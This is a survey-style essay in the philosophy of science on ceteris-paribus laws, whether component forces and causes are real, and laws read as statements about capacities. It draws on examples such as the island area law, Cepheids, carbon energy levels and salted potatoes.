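In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange (2002) relaxes this for what he calls inexact sciences. Their laws need to hold only under the suppositions that interest the science, and only closely enough for its purposes. Under Boyle's law, for example, the volume of a gas halves when the pressure on it doubles at constant temperature. Real gases depart from the law because their molecules take up room and attract one another. Scientists discovered the law before they knew this, so their "other things being equal" can't have excluded those influences. Lange concludes that the clause restricted the law to fairly low pressures, fairly high temperatures and purposes that tolerate some error. A gas can therefore deviate slightly from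 Boyle's law even when none of the recognized disturbing factors is present.

His main example is the area law of island biogeography, the study of which species live on islands and why:

S = cAᶻ.

S is the number of species of some group, such as birds, on an island once that number has settled down. A is the island's area, and c and z are constants for those animals and that group of islands. Multiplying the area by ten multiplies the number of species by 10ᶻ, whatever c is. If z is 0.25, 10ᶻ is about 1.8, so if an island of 100 square kilometres has 40 species of birds, one of 1,000 square kilometres should have about 71. Doubling the number of species would require sixteen times the area.

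Suppose the larger island turns out to have only 45 species. Whether this counts against the law depends on the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an island crowded with chicken farms, but the law is about the number of species rather than the number of animals, so an island where farmers have cleared the forest is a clearer case. If biogeographers are not trying to describe the effects of farming, this island does not count against the law. If similar shortfalls turned up on many undisturbed islands, biogeographers could no longer rely on the law and would have to revise or abandon it. Probably no one would count a result of 69 species against the law.

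The area law does help to explain the number of species on the cleared island, because it supports the claim that there would have been about 71 if the forest had remained. The loss to be explained by the clearing is therefore 26 species. But the law cannot explain why 26 species disappeared rather than 10. To explain that, we would need to know which birds depend on the forest.

Critics worry that a science could protect any law by losing interest in its exceptions. Lange answers a similar worry from Earman and Roberts by pointing out that scientists can apply even an explicitly worded law in bad faith. Suppose chemists say that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass, unless it is a polymer or a network solid such as ruby, in which chromium atoms randomly replace aluminium atoms. They then find that DNA has no fixed proportions. DNA is not strictly a polymer, because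 its repeated units are not all the same, but they could still call it one to save the law. Other chemists could give good reasons against this, and Lange thinks that reasons of the same kind settle what an open-ended clause covers.

Lange's account also faces a charge of circularity. Philosophers usually explain what would have happened in other circumstances by appealing to laws, whereas Lange explains laws by what would have happened. He replies that facts about what would have happened are basic and do not depend on laws. This avoids the circularity, but it leaves those facts unexplained, and many philosophers hoped laws would explain them.

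Lange also thinks the area law could survive changes that the laws of physics would not. He says that if birds had organs that weakened gravity's pull on them, the area law would still hold. He infers that island biogeography can give explanations that physics cannot replace.

### What normally happens

Schurz reads "other things being equal, birds can fly" as "birds can normally fly". This implies that most birds can fly, though not exactly how many, so an ornithologist can test it by counting. Schurz intends this reading for the life sciences, in which he includes psychology and the social sciences.

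Schurz gives an evolutionary argument for expecting such regularities. Organisms survive only if they stay within a certain range of states, and through natural selection they have evolved ways of correcting disturbances that would push them out of it. These corrections sometimes fail, which is why the laws have exceptions. But if they usually failed, the organisms would have died out. Schurz extends the argument to the products of cultural evolution, so "turning the ignition key normally starts the engine" can count as a law of the same type.

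Normality differs here from the ideal conditions of physics. If we imagine the masses of the other planets shrinking to zero, Mercury's path comes closer to a fixed ellipse. We can't turn a real bird into an ideal flier by removing influences, because its complicated anatomy enables it to fly. Normal birds also exist, unlike planets subject to a single force.

If a particular bird can't fly, Schurz's law implies that it is unusual. His evolutionary argument also gives a reason to look for something that has gone wrong, such as a damaged wing. This would be misleading for a penguin, which has nothing wrong with it. In either case, the explanation has to come from facts about the bird that are not in the law.

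The main objection is that a hedged law can be true even when most cases are exceptions. Kowalenko (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws: A Naturalistic Account*, suggests that sea turtles have long lives, other things being equal, although the vast majority die within an hour of hatching. Schurz can reply that organisms must be in their normal states most of the time to survive. But the turtle example seems to show that a species can last as long as enough of its members function normally, even if most don't. Schurz's argument works better for processes that an animal needs throughout its life, such as breathing.

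Wolfgang Spohn applies the idea of normality to the surrounding conditions instead. He uses the example of Hooke's law, by which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, so if 5 newtons stretch a spring by 5 centimetres, 10 newtons should stretch it by 10. This fails if someone overstretches the spring or if its material is uneven. Spohn takes the law to hold under normal conditions, which are roughly those a reasonable person expects, or at least does not rule out, for well-made springs handled with the usual care.

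He makes this precise with ranking functions, which assign each possible world a whole number that measures how exceptional it is. The most normal worlds have rank 0, worlds with exceptions to normal conditions have rank 1, and worlds with exceptions to those exceptions have rank 2. Someone who accepts Hooke's law believes that it holds in all worlds of rank 0. A world with an overstretched spring might have rank 1, and a world where the spring is made of an unusual alloy and obeys the law even when stretched that far might have rank 2.

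When a spring deviates from Hooke's law, a person with these beliefs can infer that conditions are not normal and look for what is wrong. If she also has beliefs about what overstretched springs do, those could explain the result. She would then have used Hooke's law only to recognize that there was something to explain.

Spohn's account seems to let us turn any hedged law into a strict one by adding the condition that circumstances are normal. The argument of Earman and colleagues then applies again, because we need some way of checking this condition. Spohn can point to the history of Hooke's law, which people used successfully in spring balances when they could state its conditions only roughly. Physicists have since worked out most of these conditions and explained them by the forces between molecules. This history shows that an unspecified condition can be useful while scientists are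 finding out what it contains, but not that they will always be able to find out.

### The working of a mechanism

For Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, the unspecified part of a hedged law depends on the world more than on anyone's expectations. People who say that ravens are black, other things being equal, mean to describe what the ravens' natural colouring mechanism does. A raven that someone has bleached is irrelevant. Strevens proposes that "other things being equal, Fs are G" is true if

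when conditions O hold, being F brings about G by way of the target mechanism.

The target mechanism is the one the speakers mean to describe. Conditions O are whatever the mechanism needs to succeed, which means that everything required to start it is present, nothing interferes while it runs, and nothing undoes its effect afterwards. The speakers need not know what these conditions are. Strevens compares them to someone who makes claims about gold without knowing what distinguishes it from other metals.

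Astronomers were in this position with Cepheids, stars that brighten and dim in a regular cycle. Henrietta Leavitt studied a group of them in the Small Magellanic Cloud and found that the brighter ones had longer cycles. In the version Strevens gives,

M = −2.81 log P − 1.43,

where P is the length of the cycle in days and M is the star's absolute magnitude, a measure of its true brightness on which lower numbers are brighter. A star with a 10-day cycle has a magnitude of −4.24, and one with a 30-day cycle has a magnitude of −5.58, which makes it about 3.4 times as bright. Leavitt did not know why the stars varied. According to Strevens, her claim nevertheless covered every star that varies by the same mechanism as the stars she had studied.

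A star that looks like a Cepheid but doesn't fit the formula seems at first to refute the law. If astronomers later discover that a different mechanism makes it vary, they reclassify it and keep the formula. Strevens says something close to this has happened several times, for example when astronomers separated type II Cepheids from classical ones.

He also imagines biologists who find a population of grey ravens and conclude that ravens are not always black. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked a chemical pathway in these birds. In his view, they would then say that the grey ravens had never been counterexamples. The law that ravens are black, other things being equal, does not explain why these birds are grey, because it covers only cases in which the mechanism succeeds. But knowing the mechanism does help to explain it, since the pollutant made the birds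 grey by blocking a pathway that otherwise makes feathers black.

One objection is that this makes hedged laws too easy to save. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, but in the 1970s both rose together. A mechanism exists that would produce the relationship they believed in, but only while people's expectations about inflation stay constant. This seems to let the economists add "other things being equal" and claim to have been right. Strevens replies that they were trying to describe the mechanisms actually driving Western economies at the time, and their claim was false because those mechanisms allowed expectations to change. This is a good reply when we know what the speakers intended, but people's intentions are often less definite than their later defenders suggest.

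Strevens also needs a way to tell when two cases involve the same mechanism. Cepheids differ in size and composition, and these differences must not count. He says two events have the same mechanism if they have the same causal explanation. This lets him use any of several existing theories of explanation, but it means he can't use his account of hedged laws to say what makes an explanation good.

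Sometimes there is no single mechanism to describe. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes both raise blood sugar, type 1 because the body no longer makes insulin and type 2 because cells stop responding to it properly. Researchers who had not yet distinguished them could still say something useful about diabetes. Claims that hysteria causes insomnia had a more serious problem, because the symptoms of Victorian patients diagnosed with hysteria had many unrelated causes. Strevens regards such claims as defective rather than false, because they don't pick out any mechanism that they could describe correctly or incorrectly.

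### When the details are not right

Interfering causes, such as fishing, forest clearance and pollution, produce most of the exceptions discussed so far. Fenton-Glynn argues that some laws have exceptions even when nothing interferes. He calls these laws minutis rectis laws, from the Latin for "the details being right".

His clearest example is the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not decrease. If we put an ice cube in hot water and seal the container off from its surroundings, the law leads us to expect the ice to melt. But the basic laws of motion also allow a few extraordinarily rare arrangements of the molecules from which the ice would grow and the water would get hotter, without any outside disturbance. We could add "unless the molecules are arranged so that entropy decreases", but the law would then have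 almost no content.

The logistic equation can fail for both reasons. A cull is an interfering cause. But 400 fish can also be distributed around a lake in many ways, a few of which might make the population shrink even though there is plenty of food overall. In 1993 the ecologist Alan Hastings simulated a population divided between two areas. At each step, the number in each area changed according to the logistic equation, and then a fixed share of each group moved to the other area. Some starting arrangements led to a constant total, some to a regular oscillation, and a few to unstable behaviour. Arrangements with different outcomes were so close together that predicting the result required knowing the starting numbers exactly.

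This is a problem for Woodward and Hitchcock's appeal to invariance, which requires that if we removed half the fish, the rest would multiply as the equation predicts. Removing fish also changes how the remaining ones are spread out, and they might end up in an arrangement in which they would not multiply that way. We could refuse to call such a removal an intervention, or stipulate that possibilities in which ecological laws hold are closer to the actual world. Fenton-Glynn finds both replies ad hoc.

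He would replace the law with a probabilistic one. We assign probabilities to all the ways in which 400 fish could be arranged, then add up the probabilities of the arrangements that lead to roughly logistic growth. If the total is 0.98, then under the new law such growth has a 98 per cent chance. A shrinking population is no longer an exception, since the law assigns a probability to that outcome too. Similarly, the probabilistic version of the second law gives the growing ice cube a minute chance, which explains why we never see one. If we did see one, only the exact arrangement of its molecules would explain why that particular cube grew.

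The probabilities depend on how we describe the arrangements. Callender and Cohen point out that behaviour can be very likely when we count the possible states of an ecosystem but might not be when we count the possible states of its molecules, and nobody knows whether the two counts agree. Fenton-Glynn's answer draws on David Lewis's view that the laws and chances are those in the description of the world that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. If ecological probabilities belong in that description, they are objective. Fenton-Glynn also has to assume that bad arrangements are rare in populations that the equation normally describes well. That is reasonable, but Hastings's simulation does not establish it, because even the regular oscillations in the simulation departed from the equation's predictions.

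### Reading the conditions off a regression

Kowalenko thinks that researchers in at least some sciences already specify what "other things being equal" means when they choose the variables for a regression, an equation that estimates how an outcome depends on several factors at once. Each factor's coefficient gives the change in the outcome when that factor changes and the others stay fixed in the equation.

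His example is smoking in pregnancy. Researchers in Australia, Norway and Britain measured how soon the flow of air peaks when a newborn baby breathes out, as a fraction of the time the whole breath takes. A low fraction suggests obstructed airways. In Stick and Burton's Australian study, the fraction averaged 0.415 for babies whose mothers did not smoke and 0.366 for those whose mothers smoked more than ten cigarettes a day. Stick and Burton tested 13 factors that might matter and put the five that individually predicted the fraction into their regression: the baby's age, its breathing rate, a history of asthma, the mother's high blood pressure and her smoking.

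On Kowalenko's account, "other things being equal, Fs are G" is true if three conditions hold:

1. Whenever something is F and conditions C also hold, it is G.
2. Neither F nor C is sufficient for G without the other.
3. An appropriate regression on the evidence for the law determines what C contains.

Here the law is that heavy smoking in pregnancy lowers the average fraction by 0.049, and C covers the other factors in the regression. The third condition excludes the spherical conductors, because no sensible regression would support a link between shape and conduction.

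Suppose a heavy smoker's baby has a fraction of 0.415, the same as the average for non-smokers. This is not strictly an exception, since the law concerns averages, but the regression can still help to explain it. If babies of that age tend to have higher fractions, the coefficient for age estimates how much of the expected reduction the baby's age offset. The law then implies that, at the same age, the fraction would have been lower with more smoking and higher with less. This tells us more about the unusual case than most of the other accounts can. But this explanation assumes that the effects of age and smoking add up, and they may interact. Even if they add up, the regression leaves part of each baby's result unexplained.

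Many factors that could affect a baby's breathing are missing from the regression, so a critic may say that the law is false. Kowalenko replies that leaving a factor out implies only that it makes no difference on the current evidence. If new evidence shows otherwise, researchers add the factor and the content of the clause changes. This account fits how researchers work, but it makes the meaning of a law depend on the latest regression. And if the earlier researchers were making a different claim, it is hard to say that they were wrong about smoking.

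He admits that he cannot solve a related problem. The three studies controlled for different factors, so their hedged laws have different conditions, yet the US Surgeon General combined them to conclude that smoking in pregnancy harms babies' lungs. Pooling all the conditions might produce a contradictory list. Strevens's account suggests a solution, which is that the three studies could be about one mechanism with a single set of operating conditions, even though biologists do not yet fully understand how a mother's smoking impairs her baby's lungs.

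## Whether component causes really occur

A regression attributes one part of a newborn baby's breathing result to its age and another part to its mother's smoking. But the baby has only one pattern of breathing, and nobody can observe the two parts separately. Philosophers who ask whether such parts exist have mostly argued about forces, because the rule for combining forces is simple and well known.

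### Mill's claim and Cartwright's objection

The phrase "composition of causes" comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that in mechanics each cause has its full effect even when several act together. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, then in a given time the body moves exactly as far in each direction as that force alone would have carried it. On this view, the law for each force truly describes part of what happens, however many other forces are acting.

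Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, denied that component causes really occur. Her example is two bodies with both mass and electric charge. The law of gravitation gives one force between them, which depends on their masses, and Coulomb's law gives another, which depends on their charges. The force that actually occurs matches neither. Between an electron and a proton, the electrical attraction is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational one, so the law of gravitation is not even roughly right about the total.

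She argued that when we explain an outcome by several causes, we suppose that each acts in combination just as it would alone, so each law has to keep the form it has in isolated cases. But only one outcome occurs, and it is not the one that any of the laws describes. To explain that outcome, the laws therefore have to describe outcomes that do not occur, which makes them false.

As with Snell's law, adding a condition ("if no other forces are acting") would make the law of gravitation true within Newton's theory, but the law would no longer cover charged bodies. We could instead write one longer law for bodies with both mass and charge. Cartwright accepts that this is possible here and that such combined laws sometimes explain a good deal, but in many other cases nobody has one. A law can also cover a case and explain very little. If someone asks why the quail in the garden bobs its head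 as it walks, "because they all do" is a poor answer. Cartwright also thinks that even a good combined law leaves out how each cause helped produce the result.

She replies to Mill that a body moving north-east travels neither north nor east. The first half of its journey is part of the journey, but a northward motion is not, because the body always heads north-east. If two equal forces pull a body in opposite directions, it stays where it is, although on Mill's picture they have moved it several feet each way.

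Mill's claim about distance is arithmetically correct. A body that moves 5 metres in the right direction ends up 3 metres further north and 4 metres further east. The dispute is over whether these are two effects with separate causes or two ways of describing one movement. Jessica Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, points out that resolving this dispute would not tell us which forces exist. A northward force might still be part of the actual force even if no northward motion is part of the actual motion.

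### Three newtons north and four newtons east

Suppose two strings pull a 1-kilogram puck across smooth ice, one with a force of 3 newtons to the north and the other with 4 newtons to the east. The two pulls are at right angles, so their resultant, the single force that would have the same effect, is √(3² + 4²) = 5 newtons, about 37 degrees north of east. Since a force of 1 newton accelerates 1 kilogram at 1 metre per second per second, the puck accelerates in that direction at 5 metres per second per second.

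Counting the resultant as a third force alongside the other two gives the wrong acceleration. Newton's second law uses the sum of all the forces on a body, so if the resultant were one of them, the total would be 10 newtons and the puck would accelerate twice as fast as it does. That total would then be a further force, bringing the sum to 20 newtons, and so on. In *The Composition of Forces*, Massin credits this objection to Andreas Hüttemann.

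So if forces are real at all, either some of these three do not exist or they are not wholly separate. Cartwright assumed that only the 5-newton force exists. She wrote that people add numbers that represent forces when they calculate, but "Nature does not 'add' forces." The philosopher Lewis Creary held that the 3-newton and 4-newton forces are real and the 5-newton resultant is a mathematical fiction. Massin thinks that all three are real but overlap.

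If the northward pull were gravitational, the law of gravitation would be true of it on Creary's view but not on Cartwright's.

### The energy levels of carbon

Cartwright recognized that people's intuitions about forces and motions differ, so she looked for an example in which the separate effects could not be parts of the actual one. Her example was the carbon atom, which has five distinct energy levels in its lowest-energy arrangement of electrons. She used Albert Messiah's quantum mechanics textbook, which derives these levels in three stages.

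1. The first stage takes account only of the average electrical repulsion on the two outer electrons. This gives a single energy level.
2. The second stage adds a correction for the difference between the exact electrical interaction and that average. The single level splits into three.
3. The third stage brings in spin, an angular momentum that every electron has and that makes it act like a tiny magnet. An electron moving through the atom's electric field is subject to a magnetic effect, so its energy also depends on how its spin lines up with its orbital motion. This splits the lowest of the three levels into three and leaves the other two alone, which makes five.

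It is hard to state a true law about what the electrical interaction does. The law "whenever the electrical interaction is like that in carbon, three levels occur" is false, because carbon has five. Saying instead that the electrical interaction produces three levels, which spin then changes, doesn't solve the problem, because the lowest of those three does not occur in the atom. It is neither one of the five levels nor part of one, in the way Mill thought the northward motion was part of the diagonal one.

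Quantum theory implies that three levels would occur if the electrical interaction were the only one. Cartwright agrees that this is relevant to the explanation, but she objects that no theory of explanation shows how the levels that would occur in other circumstances bear on the levels that actually occur. Physicists can also derive the five levels from general theorems about symmetry, in the way the covering-law model requires. She thinks they should, because the derivation shows that carbon is one case of a general pattern, but it does not describe how the splitting comes about in this atom.

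The carbon atom is a good counterexample to the idea that separate effects survive as parts of a joint effect, but it is less clearly evidence against component causes. At each stage physicists add a term to the atom's energy, and the earlier terms remain in the final equation. Someone could therefore say that the electrical and spin interactions are both present in the atom, that the law for each is true of it, and that together they produce the five levels.

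### Laws of influence and laws of action

Creary had defended the laws of physics in much this way, in reply to an earlier version of Cartwright's argument. He distinguished laws of influence from laws of action. Laws of influence, such as the law of gravitation and Coulomb's law, give the forces or other influences that operate in particular circumstances. Laws of action give the results of those influences, whether they act singly or together. In mechanics the law of action is Newton's second law, with vector addition to combine the forces. On this view, the law of gravitation can be true of a charged body without describing how the body moves, because the law of action describes the motion.

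Cartwright found this account plausible for many causal explanations, and conceded that Creary may well be right about forces. But she had two objections to the account as a general defence of fundamental laws.

Her first was that general laws of action are rare. One of her examples is Fick's law, which dates from 1855 and describes how a dissolved substance spreads:

J = −D · dc/dx.

J is the flow of the substance along a tube, c is its concentration, x is the distance along the tube, and D is a constant of the mixture. The minus sign means that the substance flows from where it is concentrated to where it is dilute, so in a closed tube of sugar water the concentration should even out. But if one end of the tube is warmer than the other, the temperature difference also drives a flow, which is known as the Soret effect. Physicists allow for it by adding a term to Fick's law. In a simple form,

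J = −D · dc/dx − B · dT/dx,

where T is the temperature and B depends on the mixture. If we keep the two ends at different temperatures, the flow stops when the two terms cancel, and one end stays more concentrated than the other for as long as the temperature difference lasts. Fick's law by itself would predict a flow in that situation, and there is none.

The extra term works for this pair of causes, but it does not provide a way to combine others. In 1931 Lars Onsager proposed a systematic method for such cross-effects. Clifford Truesdell objected that the method depends on pairing each flow with the right driving force, and that following its pairing rule literally would lead to the wrong choice even in very simple situations. In practice, physicists have to use their imagination each time. An engineer whom Cartwright consulted estimated that 90 per cent of engineering systems were beyond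 the available methods of statistical mechanics.

She suggested that classical mechanics may be the only discipline in which a general law of action is always available. Her own carbon example seems to supply another, quantum mechanics, where the Schrödinger equation determines the energy levels for any sum of interactions, although physicists can seldom solve it exactly. The engineer's estimate likewise shows that general equations are often too hard to use, but they can still be true. The estimate does support her view that people do not rely on such equations when they explain what a mixture or an engine does.

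In any case, this objection does not show that the laws of influence are false. Cartwright allows that they may truly describe the influences. But if they do, a large collection of special laws, such as Fick's law with its correction, describes most of what happens, and the fundamental laws describe much less than their admirers suppose.

Cartwright's second objection was that the influences may be invented. Suppose one cause alone produces E, another alone produces E′, and the two together produce a different effect, E″. If neither E nor E′ occurs in the combined case, Creary has to say that the causes produce two other things, F and F′, which then combine to give E″. Sometimes we can find such things, but there is no guarantee that we always will. Cartwright doesn't object to unobservable entities in general, but she would accept a new one only if experiments revealed in detail what causes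 it and what it causes. By this standard, we should accept component forces only if there is such evidence for them in particular.

### The case for the resultant alone

Wilson agrees with Cartwright that component forces do not exist when several causes act together, but she thinks Cartwright never showed this. Cartwright assumed that the resultant force exists and rejected only one way the components might exist alongside it.

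Wilson starts with reasons for believing in resultant forces. Newton's second law, F = ma, seems to refer to a single force, and people also seem to feel resultants. A passenger on a fairground ride that spins people against a wall feels one force and cannot pick out gravity as a separate part of it.

She then argues that the components would be redundant. On the ice, the 5-newton resultant is enough to give the puck its acceleration. The 3-newton and 4-newton pulls, if they exist, are also enough together. The acceleration would then have two complete causes, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it. This can happen occasionally, but it is hard to believe that it happens whenever two forces act on something.

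One way to keep both kinds of force without this duplication is to treat the components as parts of the resultant, so that there is only one cause in total. Wilson replies that a part of a force should point the same way as the whole and be no larger than it. Components often point in other directions and can be much larger. For instance, a pull of 100 newtons to the left and one of 99 newtons to the right leave a resultant of 1 newton to the left.

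Alternatively, the components might produce the resultant, which alone moves the body. Wilson rejects this too. A component acting by itself moves a body directly, so she thinks it reasonable to assume that it also does so when other forces are present. This is a weak step, because a force acting by itself is also the resultant, and that may be why it moves the body directly.

If she had to reject either component forces or the resultant, she would reject the components, because the second law and our experience both favour the resultant. She thinks Creary's reading of the second law, as a law about several forces acting together, conflicts with how physicists usually write it. But many textbooks write it as ΣF = ma, where Σ means that the forces are added, so the usual notation does not clearly support her.

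Wilson believes that we can do without component forces and still use the laws that seemed to describe them. On one of her proposals, the law of gravitation applies only where other influences are negligible. It helps to explain what happens elsewhere because a further law, the rule for adding forces, fixes what happens in combined cases by what would happen in isolated ones. One string alone would pull the puck with 3 newtons and the other with 4, and the rule turns these two facts into the 5 newtons that occur. (Her other proposal treats the laws as describing lasting dispositions.)

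This is a good answer to Cartwright's question of how facts about other circumstances can explain what happens in the actual ones. It works best for forces. In the carbon atom, the levels that each interaction would produce alone do not determine the five levels, because different pairs of interactions could produce the same levels separately but different levels together. Physicists need the interactions themselves, which look very much like Creary's influences.

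### The case for the components

David Spurrett, one of the critics Wilson answers, argued that we need component forces to explain why a body stays still when the pulls on it balance. Wilson replies that a resultant of zero explains this. That seems right, but we may also want to know why the resultant is zero, and we would naturally answer by citing two opposite pulls.

A harder case for Wilson is a pair of evenly matched arm wrestlers. The resultant force on each hand is zero both before the contest, when their hands touch lightly, and during it, when their hands do not move. Yet during the contest each wrestler feels pressure, and if one suddenly lets go, the other's hand will hit the table. Component forces would account for the difference. Wilson suggests that differences in stored energy might also account for it, and she puts the burden of proof on those who believe in components.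 She doesn't work out this alternative in detail, so for the moment the explanation that uses component forces is more developed.

Measurement gives component forces some further support. If we put a light spring balance into each of the strings that pull the puck, one will read 3 newtons and the other 4, and neither will read the resultant of 5. *On Component Forces in Physics* (2016) defends component forces partly on operational grounds. We can't measure gravity and electricity acting on a single charged particle in this way, since there are no strings to put the balances in.

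Massin adds that component forces can have different properties. When an apple falls, gravity acts throughout the apple and connects it with the Earth, whereas air resistance acts on its skin and connects it with the air. If there were only a single downward force, it is not clear where that force would act or what it would connect the apple with.

Another defence of component vectors, in Alastair Wilson's *Disposition‐manifestations and Reference‐frames* (2009), considers observers who are themselves accelerating. To an observer who accelerates east at 4 metres per second per second, the puck appears to accelerate due north at 3, as if only the northern string were pulling it. A component for one observer is therefore a resultant for another. Jessica Wilson answers that by choosing other accelerations we could make the puck appear subject to any force we like, including none. Most of these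 forces plainly do not exist, so the puck's appearing to be subject to a force is not evidence that the force exists.

Massin avoids the problem of redundancy by identifying the resultant with what is left of the components after they cancel. He splits each pull into a part along the resultant and a part at right angles to it.

| Pull | Along the resultant | Across the resultant | Share of the acceleration |
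| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 N north | 1.8 N | 2.4 N to the left | 36% |
| 4 N east | 3.2 N | 2.4 N to the right | 64% |
| **Together** | **5 N** | **0** | **100%** |

The two sideways parts prevent each other from moving the puck and instead put it under tension. The two forward parts move it, and together they are the resultant. The resultant is therefore not a third force that causes the acceleration a second time.

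Massin also wants to say how far each force is responsible for what happens. He imagines Tybalt pushing Romeo towards a cliff with 20 newtons while Juliet pulls him back with 10. On Massin's account, half of Tybalt's push cancels against Juliet's pull, the other half moves Romeo, and Tybalt is wholly responsible for the fall. Juliet's pull makes a difference to the acceleration but does not contribute to it. Dividing each force by the 10-newton resultant would instead give Tybalt 200 per cent of the responsibility and Juliet minus 100 per cent, which makes no sense.

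This is right if we are asking who sent Romeo over the cliff. It is less convincing as an explanation of his exact acceleration, which would have been twice as great without Juliet. Massin answers that her pull helps to explain why the acceleration is lower than it would have been, but not the acceleration that remains. Anyone who wants to know why Romeo accelerated at exactly that rate will probably want both explanations.

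The parts themselves raise a further difficulty. If only the northern string is pulling, its force is not split into parts, but once the second string starts to pull, the first force has two parts at right angles. Massin offers two explanations. Perhaps it is a basic fact about forces that they can be made up of others in this way, or perhaps the puck breaks each force into two new ones and the original no longer exists. The second explanation would bring back Cartwright's problem, since a law that assigns the puck a northward force of 3 newtons would again describe a force that isn't there.

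### Causes that interact

However this dispute ends, forces are an unusually favourable case, because each adds the same amount to the total whatever the others are doing. To see what happens otherwise, suppose an outcome y depends on two causes, x and z, in this way:

y = ax + bz + cxz.

If we raise x by one unit and hold z fixed, y changes by a + cz. If c is zero, the effect of x is always a, and the causes are additive. Otherwise they interact, and x has no definite effect until we specify z. A regression that leaves out the interaction term assumes that c is zero.

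Even the two strings interact if we measure only the size of the total force, not its direction. With neither string pulling, the size is 0. The northern string alone makes it 3 newtons, the eastern string alone makes it 4, and both together make it 5. So a is 3, b is 4 and c is −2. The northern string adds 3 newtons if it pulls first but only 1 if it pulls second. The interaction disappears once we take direction into account, so whether causes interact can depend on how we measure the outcome.

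Forces that add at every instant can also have interacting effects later on, as those of Venus and the Earth do on Mercury's orbit.

Cartwright's two laws about potatoes are that salt shortens the cooking time at a fixed altitude and that altitude lengthens it at a fixed saltiness. Suppose that salt saves 2 minutes at sea level, and that cooking in unsalted water takes 8 minutes longer on a certain mountain than at sea level. Let x be 1 if the water is salted and 0 if not, let z be 1 on the mountain and 0 at sea level, and let y be the change in cooking time in minutes. Then a is −2 and b is 8. With both changes the cooking time goes up by 6 + c minutes, but we can't determine c from either experiment.

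Potatoes in salted water on the mountain take 6 minutes longer than potatoes in plain water at sea level if c is 0, and 3 minutes longer if c is −3. Both laws hold for any value of c between −8 and 2. They therefore don't determine whether the potatoes take longer, since the combined change could be anything from a saving of almost 2 minutes to an increase of almost 8.

Measuring the combined result does not settle how much of it is due to each cause. Suppose we measure 3 minutes, so c is −3.

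| Order of the changes | Due to salt | Due to altitude | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salt first, then the mountain | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| The mountain first, then salt | −5 | +8 | +3 |

Salt saves 2 minutes if the baseline is sea level and 5 if it is the mountain. We could average the two figures to get 3.5 minutes, but salt doesn't save that amount in either place. The question "how much did the salt contribute?" has a definite answer only after we choose a baseline. The question "how much longer would these potatoes have taken without salt?" already includes one, because these potatoes were cooked on the mountain, and the answer is 5 minutes.

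A cook can discover c by boiling just one more pot of potatoes. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors, each either present or absent, have ten single-factor laws and 1,024 possible combinations. This is one reason to expect, with Cartwright, that people will often know the separate laws but not the combined one.

If we find out how the causes work, we can skip some of these experiments. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower, and dissolved salt raises the boiling point. If both factors affected the potatoes only through the temperature of the water, we could work out that temperature and then the cooking time. The changes in boiling point would be influences in Creary's sense, and we could check them with a thermometer. But the amount of salt cooks normally use raises the boiling point by only a fraction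 of a degree. If that much salt noticeably shortens the cooking time, it must also do something else, perhaps to the potatoes themselves, and we would have to find out whether it does the same thing at a lower temperature.

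## Laws as statements about capacities

A cook who expects salt to affect potatoes the same way at any altitude assumes that salt has a capacity. If laws describe such lasting powers, the law of gravitation can be true of a rising balloon as well as a falling stone.

### From tendencies to capacities

In an 1836 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Mill argued that an advanced science has no real exceptions. An apparent exception to one law, he thought, is the effect of a second law acting in the same case. "All heavy bodies fall" is false of a balloon, to use his example, but Mill thought the real law was that all heavy bodies tend to fall, which is true of the balloon too.

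Mill treated economics in the same way. Economists reason mainly from the desire for wealth, which people's dislike of work and taste for expensive pleasures constantly oppose. Other causes sometimes interfere, so he advised economists to predict a tendency towards a result rather than the result.

Whether Mill thought tendencies were real is disputed. Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach accused him of inconsistency, because he also held that a cause is always followed by its effect, and heavy bodies do not always fall. Christoph Schmidt-Petri defends him in a chapter of *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008). He points out that Mill speaks of tendencies only where causes acting together give the same result as the same causes acting in turn. Suppose a stream fills a reservoir for an hour and a drain then empties it for an hour, returning the water to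 its original level. The level also stays the same if both run at once. On this reading, someone who says that the stream "tends" to raise the level is just reporting that the two causes combine in this way. Mill also wrote that a capacity "is not a real thing existing in the objects".

In 1983 Cartwright was doubtful about reading laws as statements about powers. She allowed that we sometimes take the law of gravitation to mean that two bodies have the power to produce a certain force, which they don't always produce. But philosophers already had detailed accounts of how observations support laws that describe the facts, and she knew of no equally good account for statements about powers.

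Cartwright had accepted capacities by 1989, when she published *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*. She wrote there that "Aspirins relieve headaches" means that aspirin has a stable capacity to relieve headaches, which it keeps from one situation to the next. It does not mean that aspirins always relieve headaches, usually do, or always do in ideal conditions. She asked her readers to treat her word "capacity" and Mill's word "tendency" as synonyms until late in the book, though in her reply to Schmidt-Petri she conceded that he was probably right about Mill. *What makes a capacity a disposition?* (Cartwright 2002) extends the claim to many, if not most, of the prized laws of physics.

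### Strict laws or hedged ones

*Can Capacities Rescue Us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?* sets out the general argument for this reading, which starts from the premise that every science has laws that hold only other things being equal. We can't make sense of such laws if laws are regularities, but we can if laws attribute dispositions, which a thing may have without showing them. Earman and colleagues dispute the premise by denying that physics has any such laws.

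Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about whether the resulting laws still have exceptions. Suppose someone bitten by a venomous snake takes an antidote and survives. For Andreas Hüttemann, the law would be that the venom is disposed to kill. The venom in the survivor's blood has that disposition, so the law is strict and needs no "other things being equal" clause.

Alexander Bird keeps the word "law" for the regularity, in this case that people with the venom in their blood die. He thinks a regularity is a law if the dispositions of the things involved guarantee it. In his view, the most basic properties in nature have few or no antidotes, so their laws are strict. Other factors can interfere with less basic dispositions, such as the venom's, so their laws hold only other things being equal.

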